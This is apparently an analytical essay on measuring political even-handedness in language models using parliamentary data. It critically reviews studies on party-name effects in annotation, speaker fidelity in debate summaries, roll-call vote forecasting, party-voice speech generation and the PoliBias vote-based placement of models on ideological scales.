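The figures for the earlier years are essentially false alarms, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet. The rise since then is far too large for such errors to explain. The 15 per cent is the share of statements with at least one flagged paragraph, not the share of all text, and British statements average about 12 paragraphs.

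The evidence for speeches themselves is more limited. PoliticsHome counted the phrase "I rise to speak", which one Labour MP regards as a sign of ChatGPT, 601 times in the UK Parliament in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 times in the same months of 2024 and 227 times in 2023. An election interrupted the 2024 session and brought in many new members, who may simply prefer the phrase.

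AI-written text can lower a party's perplexity because models predict it easily. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, an old model, to measure the perplexity of personal stories before and after newer models rewrote them. Perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, to 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and to 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest of these drops equals 0.37 bits per token. If one party had 15 per cent of its text rewritten this way and its rivals had none, its average would fall by 0.15 × 0.37, or about 0.055 bits per token. That is less than a fifth of the gap between the EPP and the non-attached members.

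Text that a model writes from scratch would distort the comparison more. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), its perplexity was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human text, a difference of 1.2 to 2.1 bits per token. If such text made up 15 per cent of one party's text, it would lower that party's average by 0.17 to 0.31 bits, enough to create a gap as large as the one in the European Parliament. At 2.1 per cent, the effect would be at most about 0.04 bits. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), models also generally predicted their own text better than human text.

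All this assumes that parties use AI to different degrees. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that the researchers found no significant differences between parties, but their paper gives figures only by year and country. In Westminster, written statements come from ministers, so if ministers' offices rely on chatbots more than the opposition does, the governing party will become easier to predict whatever its ideology.

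Chatbot-written speeches cannot have affected the European Parliament results, which use speeches from 2011, but they will affect anyone who repeats the test on recent speeches to avoid leakage. Unscripted exchanges, such as interruptions and follow-up questions, are less likely to come from a chatbot, but they are short, so a researcher would have to match them carefully for length.

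## Whether models serve speakers of every party equally well

People use language models to translate text, label political statements, summarise debates, forecast votes and draft speeches. A model can do any of these tasks better for some parties than for others.

### The same statement under different party names

An Austrian party writes in its manifesto, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." It is hard to say whether that is positive or negative towards immigration without knowing which party wrote it. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested how far a party cue changes a model's answer.

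Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer published in 2018 with ten human coders. Both studies used 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian manifestos of 1986 to 2013, with all references to the party removed. Each statement then appeared either without a party name or with one of four party names inserted, as in "We Greens stand for…". The human coders saw each statement in one randomly chosen version. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave all five versions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, ten times each, and kept each model's most frequent answer. The possible labels were positive, negative, and neutral or unclear.

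The table shows how each name shifted the labels compared with the version without a name. Positive numbers mean that coders rated the statement as more favourable to immigration.

| Name added | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| Social Democrats (SPÖ), centre-left | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| People's Party (ÖVP), centre-right | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| Freedom Party (FPÖ), far right | −0.92 | −2.93 |

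These are coefficients from an ordered logistic regression that adjusts for the statement and the coder. A coefficient of *b* multiplies the odds of a more positive label by e^*b*. Naming the Social Democrats therefore triples the models' odds of giving a more positive label (e^1.10 ≈ 3) but doesn't change people's odds. All four party names affected the models' labels, while only the Greens' and the Freedom Party's names affected people's.

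The result for the People's Party is the least secure. Without the adjustment for the statement, the models' coefficient is −0.09 and not statistically significant. The size of the other effects also depends on this adjustment. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. They base this on analyses that both adjust for the statement, in which adding "Greens" raises the chance of a positive label by 46 percentage points for models and 22 for people. Without the adjustment, the models' figure is only 14 points.

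Knowing which party made a statement can help a reader understand it. If Anna Berg's Workers' Party and Karl Lind's Enterprise Party both promise "fair taxes", they probably mean different things. But if a researcher wants to know what the sentence itself expresses, the party's reputation will affect the result. GPT-4o also agreed with human coders much less when a statement carried the Freedom Party's name (0.37) than when it carried the Social Democrats' (0.68), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

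Removing party names before labelling solves most of this problem. The experiment uses manifesto sentences on a single subject, so the effect may be smaller for whole speeches, which contain more evidence of what the speaker wants. Chen and Elderson Nosti's Entity Bias Index applies the same idea to parliamentary motions.

### Whose points survive a summary

A debate summary can treat a party badly by omitting or misreporting its speakers. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured both with 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B each summarised both the multilingual transcript and the official English translation of every debate in four ways, producing 2,000 summaries.

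Each speaker then receives a fidelity score:

1. A separate model, Qwen3 30B, gets the summary and one speaker's name, and extracts everything the summary attributes to that speaker.
2. A program called BERTScore compares the extract with the original speech by matching each word in one text to the word closest in meaning in the other.
3. Recall is high if the extract covers most of the speech, and precision is high if the speech supports most of the extract. The fidelity score combines the two as F1.

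Cunningham and colleagues use an invented debate to show why the score has to be calculated separately for each speaker. In the debate, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

| Summary of the debate | Score for the summary as a whole | Average score per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
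| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate, but in different words | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Scoring the summary as a whole gives the accurate paraphrase the lowest score. Scoring each speaker separately ranks the four summaries correctly, but the paraphrase still scores only slightly higher than the summary that swaps two people's opinions. A party whose members use slang or insults could therefore score lower just because the model rewrites their words in more formal language.

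The extraction step seems reliable. Three experts judged 96 per cent of the extracts they checked, which covered 30 speakers, to be accurate. Replacing Qwen3 with other models gave similar scores, with correlations of at least 0.74.

#### Speaking order and language

Fidelity depended most on when a person spoke. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured those at the end and often left out the middle of the debate entirely. Telling a model to give all speakers equal attention didn't remove the pattern.

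Breaking the task into steps did much more. In the most elaborate version, the model first summarised each speech separately under headings for the issue, position, argument and proposal. It then summarised all the issues together, all the positions together, and so on, before combining the results. The regression coefficients in the study imply these fidelity scores:

| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
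|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in steps | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, whole debate at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in steps | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, whole debate at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in steps | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, part of the middle speakers' gain came from a loss for the first speakers. GPT-5 had favored early speakers only slightly to begin with.

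Language had a smaller effect. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a rough guide to how much training text exists. Speakers of languages with fewer articles generally fared worse, even when the model summarised the official English translation. The translators may have lost some of the meaning, since they often worked through a third language. The scoring could also be at fault, because the program that compares an English extract with a speech in, say, Estonian may be less accurate for smaller languages.

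#### The gap between parties

When speaking order was held constant, the Claude models represented left-of-centre groups more fully than others. Phi-4 had a similar gap, but only when it summarised debates in steps. When it summarised whole debates at once, it left out so many speakers from every party that no difference between parties could show. A model can therefore look politically fair because it represents nearly everyone poorly. Cunningham and colleagues plot each group's scores instead of listing them, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its exact size.

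They attribute the gap to omission, because the left-of-centre groups did better mainly on recall. But the way they score missing speakers makes misreporting hard to detect. If a summary leaves someone out, they set recall to 0 and precision to 1, because the summary attributes nothing false to that person. Suppose a summary omits five of the Enterprise Party's ten speakers, and the other five have a precision of 0.6. The party's average is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.8. If all ten Workers' Party speakers appear with a precision of 0.7, their average is 0.7. The Enterprise Party gets the higher precision score, even though the summary is less accurate about the speakers it includes from that party. Comparing precision only among speakers who appear in the summary would avoid this.

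The party comparison also doesn't adjust for the language, length or subject of a speech. A long speech loses more detail in a short summary, and the political groups draw their members from different countries. If six members of a large group make the same point, a good summary will probably mention it once. This lowers most of their scores, even though the reader misses nothing. The gap is evidence of unequal service, but something other than the speakers' politics could be causing it.

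### Forecasting how members vote

Roll-call votes offer a clearer standard than summaries because the parliament's record shows how each member voted. Of two studies that use them, one gives the model a member's speech without identifying the speaker, and the other identifies the member but doesn't provide the speech.

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, built EuroParlVote, which links about 22,000 speeches on 956 topics to the speakers' votes. Five models read the topic and a speech from a test set of 1,548 and predicted whether the speaker had voted for or against. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, covered 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. The prompt gave a member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European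 group. To explain the proposal, it added speeches by the groups' representatives in random order, with names and parties removed. The model then voted for or against the proposal, or abstained.

The table gives accuracy for two of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, when the prompt didn't include the group's name. For Kreutner and colleagues it gives a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three possible votes, weighted by how common each vote is. All figures are out of 100, but accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable.

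| Group | EuroParlVote, GPT-4o | EuroParlVote, Llama 3.2 3B | Kreutner and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Always answering "for", same votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 75.2 | 47.4 | 71.1 | 52.1 |
| Greens | 66.2 | 61.4 | 86.7 | 76.8 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 88.1 | 88.9 | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Renew (liberal) | 88.5 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| EPP (centre-right) | 83.0 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| ECR (right) | 83.8 | 53.6 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
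| ID (far right) | 86.1 | 60.0 | 52.9 | 13.5 |

Llama did worse for groups at the edges of the political spectrum in both studies, and both conclude that models do worse for such groups. But GPT-4o predicted the votes of the far-right ID better than those of the centre-right EPP. It scored lowest on the Greens, as did three of the other four models in EuroParlVote. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ParlAI Vote*, a website built on EuroParlVote, describe ECR and ID as the groups with the largest drops in accuracy, which doesn't fit the GPT-4o figures either.

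Some of Llama 3.2's difficulty comes from how Yang and colleagues balanced their test set. Members voted "for" in 88 per cent of the training examples, so the researchers built a test set with equal numbers of "for" and "against" votes. This increased the share of speeches from groups that often vote against. ID, for example, made up 5.6 per cent of the training speeches but 16 per cent of the test speeches. A model that defaults to "for" will do badly on such a group, and Lin and colleagues found that this default was among the causes of errors on ECR and ID speeches.

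More often, according to Lin and colleagues, the models relied on keywords, for example by treating "climate" as a sign of support. They also mistook criticism of a proposal for a wish to improve it. Models can make the same mistake with speeches by members on the left. In one EuroParlVote example, a member complained that plans for a carbon levy on imports lacked ambition and were unfair to poor countries, but praised the colleague who had revised them. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted a vote in favour, but the member voted against.

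Adding the group's name to the prompt often improved accuracy, especially for groups away from the centre. Gemini's accuracy for ECR rose from 76.1 to 86.9 per cent, although Llama 3.2's fell slightly. A party cue that distorts how a model labels a statement can therefore improve its forecast of a vote, because party influences how members vote. Other cues can reduce accuracy. Mistral Large's overall accuracy was 70.6 per cent when Yang and colleagues told it that every speaker was a woman, and 77.8 per cent when they told it that every speaker was a man.

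### When a party is harder to forecast for any method

Some parties are less predictable than others, so lower accuracy for a party is not enough to show bias. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 voting decisions from each of two parties, the Workers' Party and the Enterprise Party. Workers' Party members follow their party's line 980 times. Enterprise Party members follow theirs 800 times, vote against it 150 times and abstain 50 times.

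| | Workers' Party | Enterprise Party |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that follow the party line | 980 | 800 |
| Votes the model forecasts correctly | 940 | 790 |
| Difference | 40 | 10 |

The model predicts votes correctly 94 per cent of the time for the Workers' Party and 79 per cent for the Enterprise Party. A forecaster who knew both parties' lines perfectly, but nothing about individual rebels, would score 98 and 80 per cent. The model falls 4 points short of that forecaster for the Workers' Party and 1 point short for the Enterprise Party, so the 15-point gap in its accuracy does not by itself show bias against the right.

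The party line isn't a strict upper limit, since a well-informed forecaster might guess that an Enterprise member who represents Norvik will rebel over the maternity ward. But it is still a useful comparison. Yang and colleagues found that predicting everyone would vote with the majority of their group scored 88.3 per cent across their whole test set, compared with 84.2 per cent for GPT-4o. They don't give this figure for each group, which a researcher would need to separate bias from the difficulty of predicting a group's votes.

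Kreutner and colleagues do give baselines by group, but "always for" is a weak one for parties that usually vote against. If a group votes "for" with frequency *p*, always answering "for" has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1. Its weighted F1 is then:

weighted F1 = *p* × 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

The scores for always predicting "for", 13.5 on ID and 90.9 on S&D, imply that ID voted "for" about 30 per cent of the time and S&D about 94 per cent. Almost any sensible method would therefore beat this baseline on ID but struggle to beat it on S&D.

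A better comparison is a small BERT model that Kreutner and colleagues trained on speeches from 2021 to 2023. They used it to classify whether each group's spokesperson supported a proposal and assumed that the whole group would vote accordingly.

| Group | BERT | Llama 3.1 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 61.5 | 71.1 | +9.6 |
| Greens | 86.0 | 86.7 | +0.7 |
| S&D | 90.3 | 92.4 | +2.1 |
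| Renew | 89.2 | 90.0 | +0.8 |
| EPP | 82.3 | 80.4 | −1.9 |
| ECR | 53.6 | 59.2 | +5.6 |
| ID | 45.4 | 52.9 | +7.5 |

BERT performed worst on the same groups, even though it was given the group of the spokesperson who made each speech. The larger model improved on BERT most for the groups furthest from the centre. Much of the gap between these groups and the centre therefore seems to come from the votes themselves.

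For the centre-left and liberal groups, the model usually predicted the group's majority position correctly, so most of its mistakes concerned members who rebelled. For groups at the edges of the political spectrum, it often got the majority position wrong. For example, it predicted that ID would oppose a law on ozone-depleting substances, but ID supported it. Such mistakes look more like the result of a stereotype of the far right than of the unavoidable uncertainty about who will rebel.

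The best model also almost never predicted abstentions, which made up about 6 per cent of the votes. It never predicted that a group would mostly abstain, although ID did so more often than any other group. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that opposition groups can abstain for tactical reasons, while groups that need to pass legislation can't. A model may therefore predict a party's votes less accurately because of the party's role in parliament, not its ideology. EuroParlVote leaves out abstentions, which avoids this problem but also removes some of the votes that best distinguish opposition parties.

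### Reversing the speeches

Most of the speeches in the prompt favoured the proposals, which might have pushed the model towards voting "for". Kreutner and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.1 70B rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite side, using only information from the originals. Three people checked one rewritten speech for each of the 47 proposals, and in 43 cases at least two of them judged that the speech had changed sides.

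When Llama 3.1 70B was not told to play a politician, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals, and its votes were closest to those of S&D and Renew. When it was given the reversed speeches, it supported 32. The reversed speeches did not change how the two Qwen models voted.

The researchers then repeated the test with Llama playing the members of parliament, this time without writing out its reasoning first. Overall performance fell only slightly, from 77.2 to 75.3, but the effect varied by group. Simulated members of the Left, ECR and ID switched to "against" much more often, while those of S&D, Renew and the Greens mostly kept their votes. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. For a typical proposal, about 15 per cent of ID's simulated votes moved from "for" to "against", compared with none of S&D's. Some of ID's votes also moved the other way.

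Kreutner and colleagues take this as a sign that models have difficulty maintaining positions that differ from their default. If so, a user who asks a model to represent a far-right politician gets a less stable representation than one who asks for a social democrat. That would be unequal treatment even if the forecasts were equally accurate on average.

A less political explanation is that S&D supported about 94 per cent of the proposals, so a forecaster who knows this should need strong evidence to predict a vote against. ECR supported only about 45 per cent, so the speeches can more easily change the prediction for its members. The speeches are also the model's main source of information about each proposal, so reversing them may change how the model interprets the proposal itself. Kreutner and colleagues point out that the rewritten speeches may differ from the originals in length or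 style. A fairer test would compare groups on proposals where the model was equally confident before the reversal.

When Yang and colleagues removed the speeches and gave GPT-4o only the topic and the speaker's gender, its accuracy on EuroParlVote fell to 50.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. The model had therefore been using what members said, but this test can't show whether it did so equally well for every party.

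### Writing in a party's voice

*ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) tested whether models can imitate British politicians. The researchers fine-tuned five small models on 447,778 UK Parliament speeches from 2015 to 2022, labelled with 11 affiliations. The original and fine-tuned models then wrote 27,560 speeches for given parties and topics.

To score a speech, a program turns it into a list of numbers, *s*, and does the same for all of a party's real speeches, whose average is *c*. Party alignment is the cosine similarity between the two, which is closer to 1 the more alike they are:

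party alignment = (*s* · *c*) / (|*s*| × |*c*|)

Retraining improved this score for four of the five models. Results for the Conservatives and Labour, which supplied 59 and 24 per cent of the speeches, were stable across models, but those for smaller affiliations varied more. Mistral scored only 0.436 for members without an affiliation, who have little in common politically.

Koniaris and colleagues conclude that alignment depends mainly on ample training data and a coherent ideology, and less on a party's size. Their evidence for the role of data is mixed. The bishops in the House of Lords had the fewest speeches, 1,150, but Qwen2 imitated them comparatively well, with a score of 0.664. A separate measure of how difficult each party was to imitate ranged only from 0.382 to 0.456, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Training on equal amounts of text from every party would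 help to settle how much the amount of data matters.

The alignment score also ignores how close a speech is to other parties. If a speech written for the Workers' Party scores 0.62 for that party and 0.64 for the Enterprise Party, it counts as 0.62 even though it sounds more like the Enterprise Party. No human readers rated the speeches, so it is unclear whether a high score means a convincing speech or a collection of clichés. A speech might use all the words typical of nationalists and still be a caricature that no nationalist would want to deliver.

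Another test of a model's writing is how well it covers the views of a party's members. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulated Swiss members of parliament using their speeches, votes and other records from 2003 to 2023. The simulated members of each party then negotiated joint statements on 12 legislative projects that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. These statements often covered more of the members' views than the party's official communications did, but mainly for left and centre-leaning parties.

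That could mean that the models represented the right less well, or that right-wing parties' official statements already covered their members' views, leaving less room for improvement. A language model extracted the members' views from the records, so an error at that stage could affect both the simulated politicians and the standard for judging them.

### Which task comes closest to even-handedness

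Of the four tasks, summarising comes closest to measuring even-handedness as a user would experience it. Someone who reads a summary instead of the debate depends on the model to report every side accurately, and the summary can be checked against each speaker's own words. That check doesn't depend on how loyally party members vote or how closely a speech resembles the party's earlier ones. Forecasting is a less direct measure, since a model can understand a party's arguments perfectly and still fail to predict which members will rebel. Speech-writing would be a strong test if people from each party rated the drafts, but comparing the drafts with old speeches is a poor substitute for those ratings.

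The labelling experiment is better for finding a cause because only the name changes. Researchers could combine the two by having a model summarise the same debate several times with the party names switched between speakers. Anna Berg's demand to keep the ward open might appear in the summary when she is labelled a Workers' Party member but not when she is labelled an Enterprise Party member. If that happened consistently across many debates, the label would be the cause. The researchers would also need to vary the order of the speeches, since Cunningham and colleagues found that order affected the summaries more than anything else they measured.

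## Asking models to vote on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions

Chen, Elderson Nosti and colleagues asked models to cast their own votes on motions that parties had voted on, rather than predict how someone else would vote, as in the forecasting studies. They then compared the models' votes with the parties' records. Their three PoliBias datasets together contain 15,765 items and appear to be the largest cross-national benchmark built from parliamentary votes.

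| Dataset | Parliament | Years | Items | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoliBiasNL | Dutch House of Representatives | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| PoliBiasNO | Norwegian Storting | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| PoliBiasES | Spanish Congress of Deputies | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

Votes are easier to use than speeches because a vote is already "for" or "against", and a model can answer in the same form. Deciding what position a speech takes is slow and needs expertise. The parties' positions come from CHES. For Spain, the team reduced more than 270,000 votes by individual members to one position per party, the one most of its members took.

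The Dutch set is incomplete. Chen and colleagues describe their 2,701 motions as all those from 2022 to 2024, but members can introduce a motion in any plenary debate, and Louwerse and van Vonno (2024), in *Parliamentary Politics in the Netherlands*, put the number at over 5,000 a year in the early 2020s. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. A random selection would have little effect on the scores, but one that favoured certain parties' motions could change all of them.

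Most motions ask the government to do something without binding it. They take little effort to write and force other parties to take a side, so members use them freely. In a January 2025 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House, a member quoted a working group that had failed to reduce the number of motions and raised the possibility of quotas.

### What the models read

A motion usually opens with recitals, which give the reasons for it, and ends with operative clauses, which contain the request. If Anna Berg tabled a motion on the maternity ward, she might use a recital to mention families who would have to drive for two hours, and the operative clause to ask the government to keep the ward open. Chen and colleagues gave the models only the operative clauses, because recitals often contain persuasive language.

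Parties also separate a motion's considerations from its request. In the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Hoofdlijnendebat Digitale zaken* (2022), a record of votes on digital policy, the Socialist Party's Renske Leijten says her party won't support a motion even though she finds its considerations very adequate. Leaving out the considerations can make a request hard to judge, however. A motion in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag TK 18*, for example, asks the government to discuss the results of an investigation with African partners. If only the considerations explain why the investigation is needed, a model that sees just the request has to guess the reason.

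The team prompted each model to vote on the motion by answering "for" or "against". They wrote the prompt in each parliament's language and added "abstain" for Spain, where members can abstain. They used settings that make a model always give its most probable answer. A vote for counts as 1, a vote against as −1 and a Spanish abstention as 0.

Almost all the answers were usable, except that Mistral-7B gave no valid vote on 14.9 per cent of the Dutch motions (about 400).

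### From votes to a position on the CHES scales

To place the models among the parties, the team used partial least squares (PLS), a form of regression that can handle far more variables than cases. Here the variables are the motions and the cases are the parties. With a single scale and in its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Give each motion a weight according to how closely the parties' votes on it follow their CHES ratings. A motion that only right-wing parties support gets a positive weight, one that only left-wing parties support gets a negative weight, and one that everybody supports gets zero.
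2. Multiply each party's votes by the weights and add up the results.
3. Find the line that best converts these totals into the CHES ratings.
4. Put the language model's votes through the same weights and the same line.

Suppose the Workers' Party, at 2.5, and the Enterprise Party, at 7.5, disagree on ten motions. The Workers' Party supports seven of them and the Enterprise Party the other three. Each of the seven gets a weight of −1 and each of the three a weight of +1. The Workers' Party's total is then −10 and the Enterprise Party's is +10, so the line is:

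position = 5 + 0.25 × total

A model that sides with the Workers' Party on eight motions and with the Enterprise Party on two has a total of −8 + 2 = −6, which puts it at 3.5.

A method that finds only the main pattern in the votes might pick up the divide between government and opposition, as happened with speeches. PLS makes this less likely because it finds patterns that match the experts' ratings. It can still happen if the government is on one side of the scale, because the divide will then match the ratings too.

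#### Thousands of motions, but few parties

The Norwegian mapping assigns weights to 10,584 motions but is fitted to only nine parties. Many different sets of weights would reproduce the nine ratings perfectly, including some that rely on coincidences in how the parties voted. A good fit to the parties used for training is therefore no evidence that the mapping works.

Chen and colleagues checked it by leaving out one party at a time, fitting the mapping to the others and predicting the missing party's ratings. They report that votes recovered between 81 and 97 per cent of the variance in the ratings:

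variance recovered = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors / sum of squared distances from the average rating)

If the parties' ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, 81 per cent corresponds to a typical error of about 1.1 points and 97 per cent to about 0.4. The mapping can therefore distinguish a socialist party from a conservative one but may not separate two neighbouring parties. Ridge regression, another method for data with many variables, gave very similar positions for the models.

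This is good evidence that the mapping works for parties, but weaker evidence that it works for language models. A party that the team leaves out usually has allies among the remaining parties, so the mapping can place it by its resemblance to them. A language model may vote in a way that no party does, for instance by supporting both a tax cut and the spending that the tax would have paid for.

Some party records are also partly reconstructed. The Dutch party NSC existed for only part of the period, so the team gave it the earlier votes of its founder, Pieter Omtzigt. GroenLinks and the Labour Party (PvdA) merged, and the team entered a 0 where they had voted differently.

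### Where the models landed

The team tested eight general models, plus NorskGPT on the Norwegian motions and the Spanish model Águila-7B on the Spanish ones.

| Country | Left–right | GAL–TAN | Parties nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About 4 to 6 | About 5 to 6 | D66, GroenLinks-PvdA and Volt on economics; DENK, ChristenUnie and CDA on culture |
| Norway | Somewhat further left | Somewhat closer to GAL | Labour, Socialist Left, Red and the Greens |
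| Spain | Slightly further right than in the other two | Similar to the other two | The Socialists (PSOE) and the Catalan parties ERC and Junts |

Chen and colleagues summarise the models as centre-left on economics and liberal-progressive on culture in all three countries. The Dutch result doesn't fit the cultural part of that summary. On the cultural scale, GAL–TAN, the models score 5 to 6, near the middle, while D66, Volt, GroenLinks-PvdA and the Party for the Animals all score about 1 to 2. Even on economics, the models' range of 4 to 6 is centred on the midpoint of the scale.

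The team also counted how often each model voted the same way as each party. In the Netherlands, agreement was highest with the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA and DENK, and lowest with two far-right parties, the PVV and Forum voor Democratie (FvD). In Norway, it was highest with Red, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and low with the Conservatives and the Progress Party. In Spain, it was highest with the left-wing parties and low with the conservative PP and the far-right VOX.

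The two measures seem to conflict for the Netherlands. The parties whose votes the models match most closely include some of the most culturally progressive in parliament, but the mapping places the models in the cultural centre. Both results could arise if the models often vote with little regard to a motion's content.

### Where a voter who ignores the motions would land

In the example with ten motions, someone who tosses a coin for each vote has an average total of 0 and is placed at 5, halfway between the two parties. Someone who votes for everything has a total of −7 + 3 = −4 and is placed at 4, while someone who votes against everything is placed at 6. The voter who supports everything looks centre-left only because seven of the ten motions came from the left.

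The same holds for real parliaments, with one complication. The position that PLS gives a voter is:

position = average party rating + Σ b_j (v_j − a_j)

Here, v_j is the voter's vote on motion *j*, a_j is the parties' average vote on it, and b_j is the motion's coefficient, which corresponds to the weights in the example. A coin-tosser's votes average 0, so its expected position is the average party rating minus Σ b_j a_j. If the motions that parties support most widely lean neither left nor right, this sum is small and the coin-tosser's expected position is close to the average party rating.

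A weak model will also move towards the centre. If a model would side with the Workers' Party on every motion it understood, but understood only four of the ten and guessed the rest, its average total would be −4 and it would land at 4 instead of 2.5. The models' closeness to the centre in the Netherlands could therefore reflect moderate answers, a mix of left-wing and right-wing answers, or guessing, all of which look the same on the map.

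On the Spanish motions, the models form what Chen and colleagues call a "strikingly linear cluster", running diagonally across the two scales. Models that differ only in how often they vote in favour would be expected to produce this pattern. If a voter supports every motion with the same probability *p*, the expected vote is 2*p* − 1 each time, and the position moves along a straight line as *p* rises. But the line could also come from the mapping. PLS can combine the motions into one total or several, and with a single total every voter has to fall on a line. The team doesn't report how many totals it used. The line could also reflect a real difference in ideology, since a country's parties may themselves run from left and GAL to right and TAN.

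A researcher could settle much of this by mapping three artificial voters: one that always votes for a motion, one that always votes against and one that decides by coin toss. If the language models' positions were far from the line through these three points, they would have to reflect the content of the motions.

### Agreement by chance

The agreement figures have the same weakness in a simpler form. A model that always answers "for" agrees 75 per cent of the time with a party that supports 75 per cent of motions, and 40 per cent of the time with a party that supports 40 per cent, whatever the motions are about. If the model supports a share *p* of motions and the party a share *q*, and the two have nothing else in common, then:

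chance agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

| Share of motions the model supports | Chance agreement with a party that supports 75% | Chance agreement with a party that supports 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 40% |
| 80% | 65% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 35% | 56% |

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

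Suppose a model supports 80 per cent of motions, the Workers' Party supports 75 per cent and the Enterprise Party supports 40 per cent. The model agrees with the Workers' Party on 70 per cent of motions and with the Enterprise Party on 50 per cent. Most of this 20-point gap is due to chance, even though it looks like a clear lean to the left. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.14 for the Workers' Party and (0.50 − 0.44) / 0.56 = 0.11 for the Enterprise Party, so the model barely follows either of them.

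#### How often the models vote "for"

Chen and colleagues don't report how often each model voted for a motion. They mention that some models strongly tend towards one answer, but don't specify which models or which answer.

A model that favours one answer whatever the motion says will not necessarily favour "for". People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias by asking the same questions about legal texts in different forms. Given two neutral labels in English, GPT-4o chose the second 37 per cent of the time. When the same choice became a yes-or-no question, it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 63 per cent of the time. Most of the models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, so the bias was towards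 the word "no" rather than a particular view. In German and Polish, Braun found no consistent pattern.

The PoliBias prompts use "for" and "against" in three other languages, so they could bias a model toward either vote. A model that mostly voted "against" would agree by chance with parties that mostly vote "against", as the bottom row of the table shows. If those parties were on the right, the raw figures would understate the model's lean to the left.

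#### How often the parties vote "for"

The team doesn't report the parties' rates of support either. The rates are also missing from the Tweede Kamer's annual collection of figures, *Staat van de Kamer 2025* (2026), which deliberately leaves out anything about individual parties. Researchers could calculate them from the PoliBias records or, for most of the period, from the public *Dutch Parliamentary Voting Dataset* by Louwerse, Otjes and colleagues, which covers 1922 to 2023.

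Support for motions can vary greatly for reasons other than ideology. *Analyse stemgedrag dierenwelzijn landelijke partijen* (2019), by the animal welfare group Varkens in Nood, counted votes on motions about animals. The Labour Party supported only 14 per cent of them in its last year in government, and its support differed by 60 percentage points between government and opposition. A more recent example is in a transcript of a House debate on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate. Gidi Markuszower, the leader of a breakaway group, announces that his group will support only one of the day's motions. He calls many of the others sympathetic, but premature and without effect.

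Votes don't always divide parties by ideology, either. In the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verkiezingen* (2024), 12 parties, from the Socialist Party to FvD, supported a motion on elections in June 2024. It failed because the other three, the PVV, the VVD and NSC, voted against it. Those three were about to form a government with the farmers' party, BBB. PLS would give such a motion little weight, but in an agreement score it counts as much as any other. On another motion that January, the Tweede Kamer recorded 14 parties in favour and only FvD against. FvD's member then complained that the chair had wrongly recorded the party as supporting a bill. Votes taken by a show of hands can be recorded incorrectly.

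The four Dutch parties that the models agreed with most were in opposition from 2022 through 2024. Opposition parties have little reason to avoid criticizing the government, so they may well have supported most of one another's motions. If the models often voted "for", this could explain part of the high agreement. But it can't explain all of it, because the models agreed least with FvD, which was also in opposition throughout, and the PVV, which was in opposition until July 2024.

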